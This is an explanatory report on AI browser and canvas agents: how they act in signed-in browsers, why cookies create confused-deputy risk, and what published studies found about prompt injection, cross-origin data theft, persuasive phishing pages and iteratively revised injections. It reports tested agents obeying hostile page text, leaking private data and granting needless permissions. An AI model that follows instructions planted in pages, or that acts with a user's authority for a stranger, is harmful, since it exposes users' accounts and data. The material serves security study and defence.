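# Browser and Canvas Tools for AI Agents: Privileged Access, Allowed Sites and the Risks of Acting on Live Web Pages

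## What are browser and canvas tools, and how does an agent use them?

A browser tool is software that lets an AI agent open, read, click and type on web pages. A canvas tool is software that lets an agent show its user a page or a small application, usually in a panel or an embedded web view. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can work through a task over many steps. The operator is the person or organisation that configures the agent and decides which tools it may use. This is usually the user at home and an administrator in a company.

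Older, simpler tools fetch a public page and pass its text to a model, but can do little else. A browser tool can also click buttons on the page, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to email, a bank or an employer's systems. Most of the security problems with browser tools arise because they combine this access with reading pages that anyone could have published.

### The observe-and-act loop

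The model controls the browser indirectly, through ordinary software. It receives a description of the current page and writes a short structured request, such as "click element e12". The software carries out the request in the browser and sends back a new description of the page. This cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished or abandons it.

The description is either a text outline or a screenshot. Browsers already build a structured outline of each page for screen readers, and a browser tool can give that outline to the model as text. *Snapshots*, part of the manual for Microsoft's open-source browser-automation library Playwright, uses a to-do page as its example. The outline lists a heading, a text box, two checkboxes and a few links, each with a short reference such as e5 or e10, and the model ticks a box by naming its reference. With a screenshot, the model gives the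 pixel coordinates for the click, as in the optional "vision" mode described in Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse*. An outline is compact and makes clear which button the model means, but it can miss things that a page only draws, such as a map. A screenshot shows roughly what a person would see, but the model has to get the coordinates right.

An agent can also combine the two methods. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and can instruct through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can print the reference labels on top of a screenshot. OpenClaw's *Browser control API* requires a reference from a recent snapshot for ordinary clicks and typing, and reserves coordinates for cases where the visible position is the only reliable target.

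Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to book a dental check-up for Thursday afternoon. With the commands in OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools*, the task might run like this:

1. The model requests "navigate" with the address of the clinic's booking page. The result already includes a snapshot of the loaded page, which lists a menu for the type of visit, a date field and a button marked "Find times".
2. The model requests three actions by reference: choose "Check-up", enter Thursday's date, press the button.
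3. The page now shows different content, so the model asks for another snapshot. It lists two free slots, 2:00 and 3:30.
4. The model picks 3:30, and a form appears. It types in the name and phone number that the user supplied.
5. One button remains, "Confirm booking". The model clicks it, takes a last snapshot to see whether the page shows a confirmation, and reports back to the user.

The click in step 5, unlike the earlier ones, has an external side effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own environment. Before that click, closing the tab would have left the clinic's diary as it was. Afterwards, somebody may have to telephone the clinic to reverse the change. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan before Google's browser agent starts, and Chrome "aims to" ask again before the agent submits a web form or schedules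 an event.

Even this small errand can go wrong. The page can change after the model reads it and before it clicks. For some types of snapshot, OpenClaw ties each reference to the exact control it captured, so if the 3:30 button has disappeared, the click fails and the model must look at the page again, rather than clicking another button with the same name. The model may also see only part of a long page, since OpenClaw's command for extracting a page's text stops at 40,000 characters. The text it does see includes whatever else is on the page, such as adverts, patient reviews and comments by strangers. OpenClaw therefore marks page text as untrusted external content, but the label doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it that way.

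### Cookies, origins and prompt injection

A website has no built-in way to recognise a visitor from one request to the next, so it gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with later requests to the same site. When a user enters the right password, the site issues a cookie that serves as proof of the login. During a signed-in session, the browser holds a valid login cookie and the site accepts its requests as that user's. The site checks the cookie rather than who is at the keyboard, so a request that an agent triggers normally carries the same proof of identity as one that the user triggers.

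A browser profile stores cookies, saved logins, history and extensions. One browser can hold several profiles, each with different logins or none. Much of the difference between browser agents depends on which profile each one is given.

Browsers also keep websites apart from each other. They identify each site by its origin, which is the combination of protocol (encrypted or not), host name and port (a number that identifies a particular service on the host). Under the same-origin policy, code on a page from one origin cannot read the content of a page from another, so a person can keep a bank account open in one tab and a dubious forum in the next without the forum's code copying the balance. The policy restricts the code inside pages but not the person looking at both tabs, and an agent that can read both tabs is in much the same position as that person.

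Prompt injection exploits that position through text that the agent reads and the model wrongly treats as instructions. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page through the same channel, as words, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will obey only the user. The injected text may be in a website, an email or a document, and it may be readable by the agent but invisible to the user. Google warns its users that such an instruction could make the agent take private information from their emails and post it on a public website. In the dental example, the text might be in a patient's review on the clinic's page. The attacker would only need to write something where the agent will read it, without breaking into the clinic's systems, the browser or the user's computer.

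### Four ways to give an agent a browser

The cautious approach is to give the agent a separate browser profile. The agent's software starts its own copy of the browser and sends it commands through the debugging interface that Chrome and related browsers provide for developers. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes OpenClaw's default setup as an agent-only browser that never touches the user's personal profile. The browser built into OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app also keeps its own cookies and history. Such a profile starts out separate, but the user can sign in to sites inside it, and on a Mac OpenClaw can copy selected cookies into it from a personal profile, which gives the agent those logins too.

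The agent can instead attach to the user's own signed-in browser. It connects to the running copy of Chrome through the same debugging interface. Chrome blocks the connection until someone approves an "Allow remote debugging?" prompt, so a person has to be at the computer the first time. OpenClaw rates this as riskier than the isolated profile because the agent can act inside the user's signed-in session.

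A browser extension also gives the agent access to the same logins. The user installs the extension, which receives the agent's commands and carries them out inside the browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists one permission that lets the extension read the text of web pages and another, named "debugger", that lets it click, type and take screenshots. OpenClaw recommends its extension for users who send instructions by phone while away from their desks, because this method does not trigger Chrome's debugging prompt. As a result, nobody has to be present when the agent connects.

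Finally, the browser can run on someone else's computer, with the agent controlling it over a network. OpenClaw supports several such commercial services, and OpenAI runs its own. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task there can continue after the user shuts the laptop, but it pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. This cloud browser cannot use the accounts already signed in on the user's device. If the user signs in to a site in the cloud browser, that session may stay active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

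The accounts a browser is signed in to matter more here than where it runs. A remote browser signed in to a user's email exposes that email, while a local one with an empty profile does not. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and local development, and the Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing profile and signed-in sessions. Most of the tasks people most want to hand over, such as email, expenses and work in the company's customer database, need those sessions. *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's guide to using the extension with its coding agent, lists Gmail, Salesforce and LinkedIn among the typical sites.

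### What a canvas does differently

Unlike a browser tool, which acts on other people's pages, a canvas tool displays pages the agent has written. If the user in the dental example had asked for a comparison of three clinics, the agent could have written a small page with a table of prices and free slots and shown it beside the chat. Displaying that page would not change anything at the clinics or notify them.

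In OpenClaw the agent does this by writing a "widget", a self-contained page in HTML, the language of web pages. OpenClaw's *Show widget* describes software that checks the widget's scripts for syntax errors, stores the page and displays it in the conversation, on a dashboard or in a panel on a Mac. The widget runs in an isolated origin, so its scripts cannot directly reach OpenClaw's control interface or the Gateway, the central program that runs the agent. It may load code libraries, styles and fonts from seven public hosts. A canvas still has security problems of its own, because in the main web interface a button inside a widget can send text into the chat as if the user had typed it, although only in the few seconds after the user clicks or presses a key.

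An earlier version of OpenClaw's canvas let the agent open any web address or local file in the panel, run JavaScript in it and capture an image of the result, which made it similar to a browser. The version in OpenClaw's *Widget panel* has only three commands, which show the panel, load a document and hide the panel, and it loads only stored widgets or the app's own canvas files. Older accounts of the canvas may describe the earlier version.

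OpenClaw groups browser and canvas as user-interface tools, so that an operator can allow or refuse them with one entry. An earlier copy of OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* listed only those two tools in the group, but OpenClaw now lists six, including a terminal. An operator who allowed the group when it held two tools may therefore be allowing others without realizing it.

A canvas can also control a browser. GitHub's *Chromium Control Canvas*, an add-on for the Copilot coding assistant, provides a canvas panel with an address bar and a few buttons that control a real browser window, which opens separately. The panel is a canvas tool, but the window, which the agent can also operate directly, requires the same caution as any other browser tool.

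### Who offers these tools in late 2026

OpenAI has the widest range of these tools. *Using your computer and browser* describes three options for ChatGPT users, which are the built-in browser, their regular Chrome and control of desktop apps. OpenAI also offers the cloud browser. In October 2026 the company extended what ChatGPT can do in tabs the user already has open. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reported that the ordinary Chat mode only reads these tabs, while Work mode can also send messages, fill in forms and download files. ChatGPT can use the user's ChatGPT history and connected plugins to fill in the forms, according to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome*. An agent filling in a form on a stranger's website may therefore have access to much more information about the user than the form asks for.

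Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, an extension that its coding agent, Claude Code, can also control. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, Claude opens new tabs in a visible window and shares the browser's login state, so it can access any site where the user is already signed in. When it meets a login page or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors, it stops and hands over to the user.

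Google makes both the model and the Chrome browser, so its agent, auto browse, needs no add-on. Auto browse works across the user's open tabs, and with permission it can have Google's password manager sign in to sites without sharing the password with the model. Google calls the feature experimental and limits subscribers to 20 or 200 tasks a day, depending on the plan. In July 2025, Microsoft launched Copilot Mode in its Edge browser, and Perplexity launched Comet, a complete browser built around its assistant.

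OpenAI also once had a complete browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which it launched in October 2025 and withdrew about ten months later (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set the withdrawal date as August 9, 2026, and the company directed users to the desktop app and the Chrome extension instead. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, saw this as a change of strategy more than a retreat from browsers.

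Researchers tested Atlas while it was on the market, but it has since been withdrawn, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it no longer receives updates. Whether a finding still applies depends on where the weakness was. Flaws in Atlas's own windows and menus probably disappeared with it. The model's tendency to follow instructions it finds on a web page could easily remain, since ChatGPT still reads web pages in the desktop app and in Chrome. Only tests of those products can show whether it does.

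## What can an agent reach once it controls a browser?

An agent in a signed-in browser can reach whatever the user could reach there without typing a password again. That may include an inbox, an online shop with a saved card and an employer's shared documents. Websites will usually treat the agent's actions as the user's own.

### The cookie carries the user's authority

A login cookie usually holds a random value called a session identifier. The server uses that value to look up the session when a request arrives, according to Barth, who wrote the 2011 standard for cookies. The browser sends the same value with the agent's requests as with the user's.

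Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permission that accompanies a request automatically, without anyone deciding to use it for that purpose. The address in a request identifies the thing wanted, and the cookie authorises access to it. Bingler (2026) explains in *Cookies*, the current draft revision of the standard, that an attacker can choose the address while the browser still supplies the authorisation.

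Websites can ask agents to identify themselves, and Amazon's terms of service require it. A developer could do this by putting the agent's name in the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send to name the software making a request. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet browser used customers' signed-in accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's. Perplexity had declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

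A US district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's AI agents in March 2026, and an appeals court vacated it in August. The appeals court reasoned that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. For now, the agent's visit counts as the user's, both under the ruling and by the cookie that identifies the visitor to the site. This becomes a problem when the agent follows a stranger's instructions instead of the user's.

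### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

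Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. Protecting only the billing file would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and no way to specify which to use. Hardy's solution was a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. To overwrite the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, which the user did not have.

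Web browsers have for years had their own version of the problem, called cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site and the browser adds the visitor's login cookie. *Defeating Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks with Browser-Enforced Authenticity Protection* describes this as a confused deputy attack with the browser as the user's deputy. Websites can now mark a cookie "SameSite" so that the browser withholds it from some or all requests that begin on another site. They can also put a secret value in their own forms and reject any submission without it.

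These defences depend on where a request starts, so they do little against a misled agent. If the agent opens the shop's page and presses a button there, the request starts in the right place and includes the secret value. The agent is also easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, which took only a file name from the user. An agent reads whole pages of other people's writing, and any of it might change what it tries to do next.

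### What seven products could read

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how much of this authority agents have. The two University of Washington researchers tested the latest stable versions of seven products on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. They ran ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode, which let ChatGPT act on pages.

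The test used simple pages on two domains, each with different facts about a fictional Alice. She liked cats on one page and horses in a frame, which is a separate page embedded in the first. If an agent looking at the outer page reported that Alice liked horses, it had read the frame. A second tab mentioned koalas. Other pages had text hidden from the user, text that depended on a cookie, and input boxes for ordinary text and a password.

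The table below shows the results most relevant to moving data between sites. "Theft" means that a hostile page obtains content from another origin through the agent.

| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Reads a masked password | Types on a page when the user asks | Result for theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | Preconditions not found |
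| ChatGPT Atlas, without agent mode | No | Through chat memory | No | Asks to switch to agent mode | Preconditions not found |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, in its logged-in setting | Yes | Complete demonstration |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, using auto browse | Preconditions found |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Preconditions found |
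| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | Preconditions not found |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | Preconditions not found |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | Preconditions found |

A "yes" means that the agent performed the action at least once. Before recording a "no", the researchers tried at least three times, each in a new chat. The table therefore shows what can happen, but not how often. A "no" can also mean that the model refused to do something the software allowed. In early trials, for instance, Atlas without agent mode sometimes included a frame's text in its summaries, but it had stopped by the time of the recorded tests.

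Every product saw pages as the signed-in user would, although agent mode in Atlas did so only after the researchers chose its logged-in setting. Claude in Chrome and Atlas in agent mode also reported masked passwords, which appear as dots on the screen but as readable characters in the page's underlying structure. Claude in Chrome could also run its own JavaScript inside pages and frames, which no other product did. The researchers considered this the most dangerous capability an agent could have, because it allows arbitrary code to run on someone else's page.

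### One demonstrated attack

Roesner and Kohlbrenner succeeded in stealing data only on Atlas in agent mode. Their hostile page contained a frame from another origin and a simplified prompt injection. When the user asked for a summary, the agent copied the frame's text into the hostile page, which sent it to a server the researchers controlled. A hostile frame also succeeded in taking content from the page around it.

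The attack works only if the agent reads content from both origins, obeys the injected text and can put what it has read somewhere the attacker can collect it. Edge with Copilot freely read tabs from different origins, but it could not type into a page, so an attacker could not extract the data that way.

When the hostile page is the outer one, the attack also depends on the target site's settings. Many sites block other sites from embedding them in a frame. Those that allow it may still appear signed out, because the browser sends a login cookie to a frame on an unrelated site only if the target site has set the cookie to permit that. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say that, for these reasons, embedded pages on the modern web generally contain no secrets. They were more worried about the reverse, such as a malicious advert inside a webmail page. The user opened the webmail page directly, so it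 loads with its normal cookies, and the attacker only has to get an advert onto it.

The researchers found that the agents in Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet could read across origins and type into pages, but they had no working injection for any of the three. All three refused a simple request on a page, even though the user had asked them to do what the page said. In a separate demonstration, Claude in Chrome followed instructions in a frame from another origin and changed the text of the outer page, but only after the user had confirmed the action. This illustrates what the researchers call action forgery, in which one site uses the agent to act on another, but it does not show that an attacker could have made Claude do it without the user's agreement.

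Chat memory can also carry information from one site to another. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list seven animals that Alice liked, drawn from different pages and earlier conversations. A false statement on a malicious page could enter the same memory without any injected instruction. The researchers' example is a fake bank site with a false phone number, which the agent might later repeat when the user asks how to contact the bank.

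### The vendors' replies

The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers considered thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, but a later University of Washington account lists it as also having declined. Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Gifts from Microsoft, whose Edge browser was among the more restricted products, partly funded the research.

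OpenAI's objection is weak for its own product, Atlas, because that was the only one on which the researchers moved data between origins. However, they used a simplified injection and did not try to develop a sophisticated one. The objection is stronger for the three products where no injection worked. An agent that never followed instructions from a web page would not carry out this theft, however many frames it could read.

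The researchers' main point still holds despite this objection. An ordinary browser enforces the same-origin policy in code, which blocks a forbidden read whatever the hostile page contains. In the less restricted agents, protection depends on how well the model recognises hostile text, and models do not behave the same way every time. A vendor that waits for a complete attack before treating this as a flaw is relying on nobody finding wording that gets past the model.

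In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents handle private data on one page and then visit a page from another origin that contained an injected instruction. Atlas wrote the exact data into the second page in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet also leaked data with each of the three models they tried. The pages were synthetic imitations of banks, shops and social networks, and each pairing of sites had only three runs. The researchers did not test Google's Chrome with Gemini or Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Comet leaked data when running both companies' models, but that doesn't show how their own products would have behaved.

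Some leaks happen without an attacker. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on it. The page contained a frame from another origin, and the agent copied the frame's private text into the box in every run. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two pages separately and neither contained an injection. Requiring an end-to-end attack as evidence of risk would therefore overlook leaks from embedded frames.

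Wang and colleagues also built a fix for BrowserOS. It labels information with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different origin. This removed the violations in their tests and added about 2% to 6% to the running time. The user still has to notice when a transfer is a bad idea.

### Giving the agent less of the page

A simpler fix is to show the agent less. Firefox AI Mode had the most limited design in the study. When the user pressed a "Summarize page" button, Firefox sent the model the text of the outer page without any frames, so a hostile frame could not influence the summary. The user could see exactly what Firefox had sent. The agent could not type anything into a website, so it also could not book the dental appointment from the earlier example.

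Agents that use the browser as a person does can make the booking, but they need much more access. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that this approach "undermines decades of work in browser security", while the restricted approach severely limits what an agent can do. They don't think better models or more warnings will resolve this conflict between security and usefulness, since a model's behavior can't be guaranteed and people tire of prompts. They would prefer browsers to isolate agents by origin and track where each piece of information came from. Google has described limits on the origins that Chrome's agent may use for a task, but the researchers found it unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant.

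The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers altogether for now. In a Q&A updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead recommend caution, especially with Claude in Chrome, because it can run code in pages. Both pieces of advice predate many product updates, including the withdrawal of Atlas, so the table describes the products as they were in early 2026, not their current versions.

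### What each profile puts at risk

Users can choose which logins to give an agent that clicks and types. In a new, separate profile, the agent has none of the user's cookies, so even a successful injection cannot make it open their email or order from their shopping account. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends this kind of isolation because it also keeps the agent away from the user's browsing history and stops a hostile page from altering their existing logins. The drawback is that the agent cannot use the user's accounts unless they sign in again in the new profile.

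An agent with an empty profile can still do harm. In the dental example, a hostile review could make it book the wrong appointment or send a stranger the patient's name and phone number, which the user supplied in the chat. The agent can also download a dangerous file. If the browser runs on the user's computer, it may be able to reach devices and services on the same private network, so OpenClaw blocks private network addresses by default.

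If the agent uses the user's everyday profile, the same review might lead it to the user's inbox, their employer's files or any other account that is still logged in. Limiting the agent to selected tabs reduces what it can see at the start, but tabs in one profile normally share cookies, so if the agent can open a new address in a permitted tab, it may already be signed in there.

Each login the user adds to a separate profile makes it more like their everyday one. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* advises turning off browser sync and password managers in the agent's profile where possible, since they could bring in the user's other credentials. A profile with a single login exposes mainly that account, but an email login exposes more than most because many other services send password-reset links by email.

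## How often do hostile web pages redirect browser agents in tests?

In published tests, hostile web pages redirect browser agents anywhere from 0% to more than 95% of the time. The result depends mainly on which model runs the agent, how much effort the attacker makes and what the researchers count as success. Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which an attack reaches a stated goal, but the goal varies between studies.

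### How outside text reaches an agent

An attacker's text can reach the agent by several main routes:

- Page text. The owner of a hostile site controls all of it, including text that human visitors cannot see.
- User reviews and comments. The site may be honest, but strangers can write on it.
- Adverts. An advertiser supplies one part of a page that belongs to somebody else.
- Embedded frames. Some agents read a frame from another origin together with the page around it, as the University of Washington tests showed.
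- Images. An agent that works from screenshots can read words inside a picture.
- Documents. The agent may open a shared file or an email attachment as part of its task.
- Tools that a site offers to agents through WebMCP, a proposed web standard.

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) names malicious sites, third-party frames and user reviews as sources of injection. Anthropic also mentions manipulated images and deceptive interface elements.

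An attacker's text can mislead an agent with false data alone, without giving it an instruction. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat false data as a separate route of attack, for example when an attacker supplies a wrong value that the agent then uses in a payment. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can falsify identifiers that an agent trusts.

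### Tools offered through WebMCP

WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) lets a website describe its functions to an agent as named tools with defined inputs, so the agent doesn't have to work out what a button does from its label and position, as it normally would. The dental clinic in the earlier example could offer one tool that lists free slots and another that books one, and the agent would call them instead of working through the form. Google (2026) says this is more reliable than clicking. Websites can try WebMCP with real visitors in a public trial that started with Chrome 149, but the design may still change.

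Google's security guidance for agent developers (2026) describes two ways to attack an agent through these tools. A hostile site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. A legitimate site's tool can also return text that strangers wrote. The clinic's tool would do this if it included patient reviews with the free slots. Because the model cannot guarantee safety, the guidance recommends limiting how much text a tool can return, marking that text as untrusted, restricting the agent to origins relevant to the task and asking the user to confirm actions.

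In its companion guidance for websites (2026), Google asks sites to label their tools, with separate labels for tools that return outside content, tools that take serious actions such as transferring money, and tools that change nothing. By default, other websites cannot see or use a site's tools, and a frame from another origin cannot offer tools.

The labels let an honest site warn agents about text from strangers, but a hostile site can omit the warnings or label a harmful tool as read-only. Google tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise, but the site writes both the description and the labels. An agent therefore needs another reason to trust the site before it skips a confirmation.

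### Diverted agents and completed attacks

The benchmarks below used ordinary pages, so their results may not apply to WebMCP tools. *WASP*, an early and much-cited benchmark published by Evtimov and colleagues in 2025, used simple injections written by people and tracked whether each attack achieved the attacker's final goal.

Later papers quote very different attack success rates from WASP. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 16% to 86%, while *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) gives 0% to 17% for complete attacks. The higher range counts agents that began to follow the injected text, and the lower one counts attacks that reached their goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, began to follow the injected text in 58.3% of cases.

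Many of the diverted agents failed to finish the attack because they could not carry out several steps in a row. This gave users some accidental protection in 2025, but it is a poor reason to trust later agents, because a more capable agent could complete more attacks without being any easier to fool. The higher range still overstates the harm that agents did at the time.

### Pages that persuade

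Wu and colleagues studied social engineering, which relies on deception and persuasion rather than a technical flaw. Their pages presented an unsafe step as part of the agent's task, with no instruction to abandon it. For instance, a request for a bank card number was added to the end of a customer survey. Fake login pages use the same approach.

The researchers tested five open-source agent frameworks, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 500 tasks covering shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, ranging from 62.6% to 72.0% across frameworks. Agents were most likely to grant unnecessary permissions, such as camera access (80.9%), and least likely to disclose sensitive details, such as card numbers (56.4%).

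Small changes in a page's wording had a large effect. In one experiment, an agent had to register for a course using a form that ended with an unsafe request. Agents complied 55% of the time when the page gave no reason for the request, and 78% when it presented the request as another step in registration. In another experiment, removing words such as "official" and "government" from the pages lowered the average success rate by 14.3%.

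An attack counted as successful in this study if the agent's log contained the unsafe action, such as typing the test card number into the form. The success rate was highest, at 81%, in a group of tasks where the user had asked for the kind of action that the page requested and only the circumstances were suspicious, such as a misspelled bank address. The rate was about 54% when the action conflicted with the user's request, which is a better measure of how often a page could make an agent act against its user's instructions.

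Wu and colleagues repeated some of the attacks on 104 test pages cloned from 26 real websites, to check that the simplified pages had not made the attacks too easy. The success rate fell by 12.4%, which they attribute to agents getting lost or choosing the wrong element on complex pages, rather than to greater caution. The model's age is a bigger limitation, because GPT-4o came out in 2024 and these results do not show how a current model would behave.

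Wu and colleagues also built a defence called SUPERVISOR, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. It compares the page with what the agent already knows, such as an employer's correct address, and checks whether the action goes beyond the user's request. SUPERVISOR reduced the attack success rate by 78.1% on average, so roughly one attack in seven still succeeded. It made tasks take 7.7% longer and lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 81.7% to 79.0%.

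Those drawbacks are modest, but the tests favoured the defence. In one example, the agent had background information that a job application required no sensitive details, so a request for an ID number clearly contradicted it. Real users seldom supply such facts. SUPERVISOR also failed on vague requests such as "complete the form", where it could let the agent give away more personal information than the user intended. The researchers did not test SUPERVISOR against attackers who had adapted to it.

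### Older attacks on newer models

Saban tested whether techniques from earlier papers still worked on newer models. The test environment had eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and 56 attack templates that Saban wrote by hand. Of the benchmark's 793 agent runs, 564 tested the older Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o on short reading tasks. The attacks succeeded in 6.2% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.9% on GPT-4o, mostly by persuading the agent that its task was finished and it should stop.

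No attack succeeded in the 140 episodes behind the main result, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked on longer tasks. Saban excluded another 18 episodes on a bank-balance task because the correct balance had changed during the experiment. The agent stopped early in two of the excluded episodes.

The attacks never succeeded in 140 episodes, which is strong evidence against a high success rate but doesn't rule out a low one. Saban calculates a 95% upper bound of 2.6%, so the result is compatible with a success rate of about one in 40.

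The agent's instructions made little difference. Saban ran 24 episodes with Sonnet 4.6 under four sets of instructions, and the agent resisted every attack, even when told to follow any notice it found on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training rather than from warnings in its instructions, but each set was tested in only a few episodes.

An automated attacker that tried random additions to the text also failed in all 100 runs. It had at most five attempts at each combination of task and attack, and the whole experiment cost about $10. Saban describes this attacker as the cheapest of its type and does not rule out that a stronger one could succeed.

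Attackers had more success with images and messages. Saban ran 50 cases from another benchmark, VPI-Bench, on the same two models. The agents took a step towards the attacker's goal in one of 30 cases with pop-ups, and in five of 20 cases with hostile text in a chat message or email. These figures count attempts, and login pages stopped most of those attempts from going further.

The same models were much easier to attack outside the browser. Saban gave them coding tasks with hostile instruction files like those developers share. The most effective method succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6, and the highest attack success rate on GPT-5.4 was 79 of 100. Saban suggests that model developers have trained heavily against attacks on web pages and much less against attacks through instruction files. An operator who gives an agent both a browser and a terminal therefore cannot rely on the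 browser result alone.

Saban also checked whether outsiders could reproduce six earlier papers on attacks. Four had used at least some models that were no longer available, and their researchers had not released the exact attack text, though Saban rates two of the four papers as partly reproducible. Without the same text and models, nobody can tell whether a lower rate today reflects safer agents or weaker attacks.

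Saban thinks the earlier rates were high mainly because researchers used automated training to find unusual wording that works on models. That explanation fits some of the papers but not WASP, whose injections were simple and written by people. Better models probably account for more of the difference there. Saban tells readers not to cite the benchmark as evidence that agents are safe in deployment.

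### Attackers who can revise their text

A real attacker whose first attempt fails can write another. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Perplexity, measured how much these further attempts matter. They collected 32,187 injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the injections unchanged but rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy.

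The researchers then tested seven models on 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation files, messages and private data. They automatically checked the agent's answer, any changes in the sandbox or both to determine whether the attack had met its goal. The unchanged injections succeeded on only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model.

When an injection failed, an automated system revised it based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts. The attack success rate rose to 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 65.2% for GPT-5.5. For the other five models, it was between 78.8% and 95.4%. Injections found on live sites are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

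Many of these successes changed only the answer the agent gave the user. When the attacker wanted the agent to change something in the sandbox, the success rate was 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5, but still 59% to 91% for the other models. A false answer can also cause harm, as in the earlier example of the fake bank's phone number, but the sandbox figures matter more to an operator deciding whether to let an agent send messages or make payments.

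The attacker in this test had advantages that a real one might lack. After each failure, the system reset the task and examined the agent's work to see what had gone wrong. An attacker who puts text on a public page usually learns much less about a stranger's agent. The revision test also left out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which the researchers included elsewhere in the study.

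### Detecting an attack and resisting it

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same project, tested whether models could tell when a page contained an injection. The models classified pages without carrying out tasks, so the results are not attack success rates. The benchmark has 14,719 constructed pages, some hostile and some harmless, and the harmless ones include features that resemble attacks.

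Averaged across more than 20 models, detection accuracy was about 87% to 92% when the attack was in a part of the page that visitors do not see, but only about 75% when it was blended into a visible paragraph. The hidden text that often appears in demonstrations is thus easier to catch. A user could notice a visible attack, but may not be watching while the agent works.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own detector, which did better than the general models. In the results published with the dataset, *BrowseSafe-Bench* (2025), about 98% of the detector's alarms were correct, but it missed roughly one hostile page in six.

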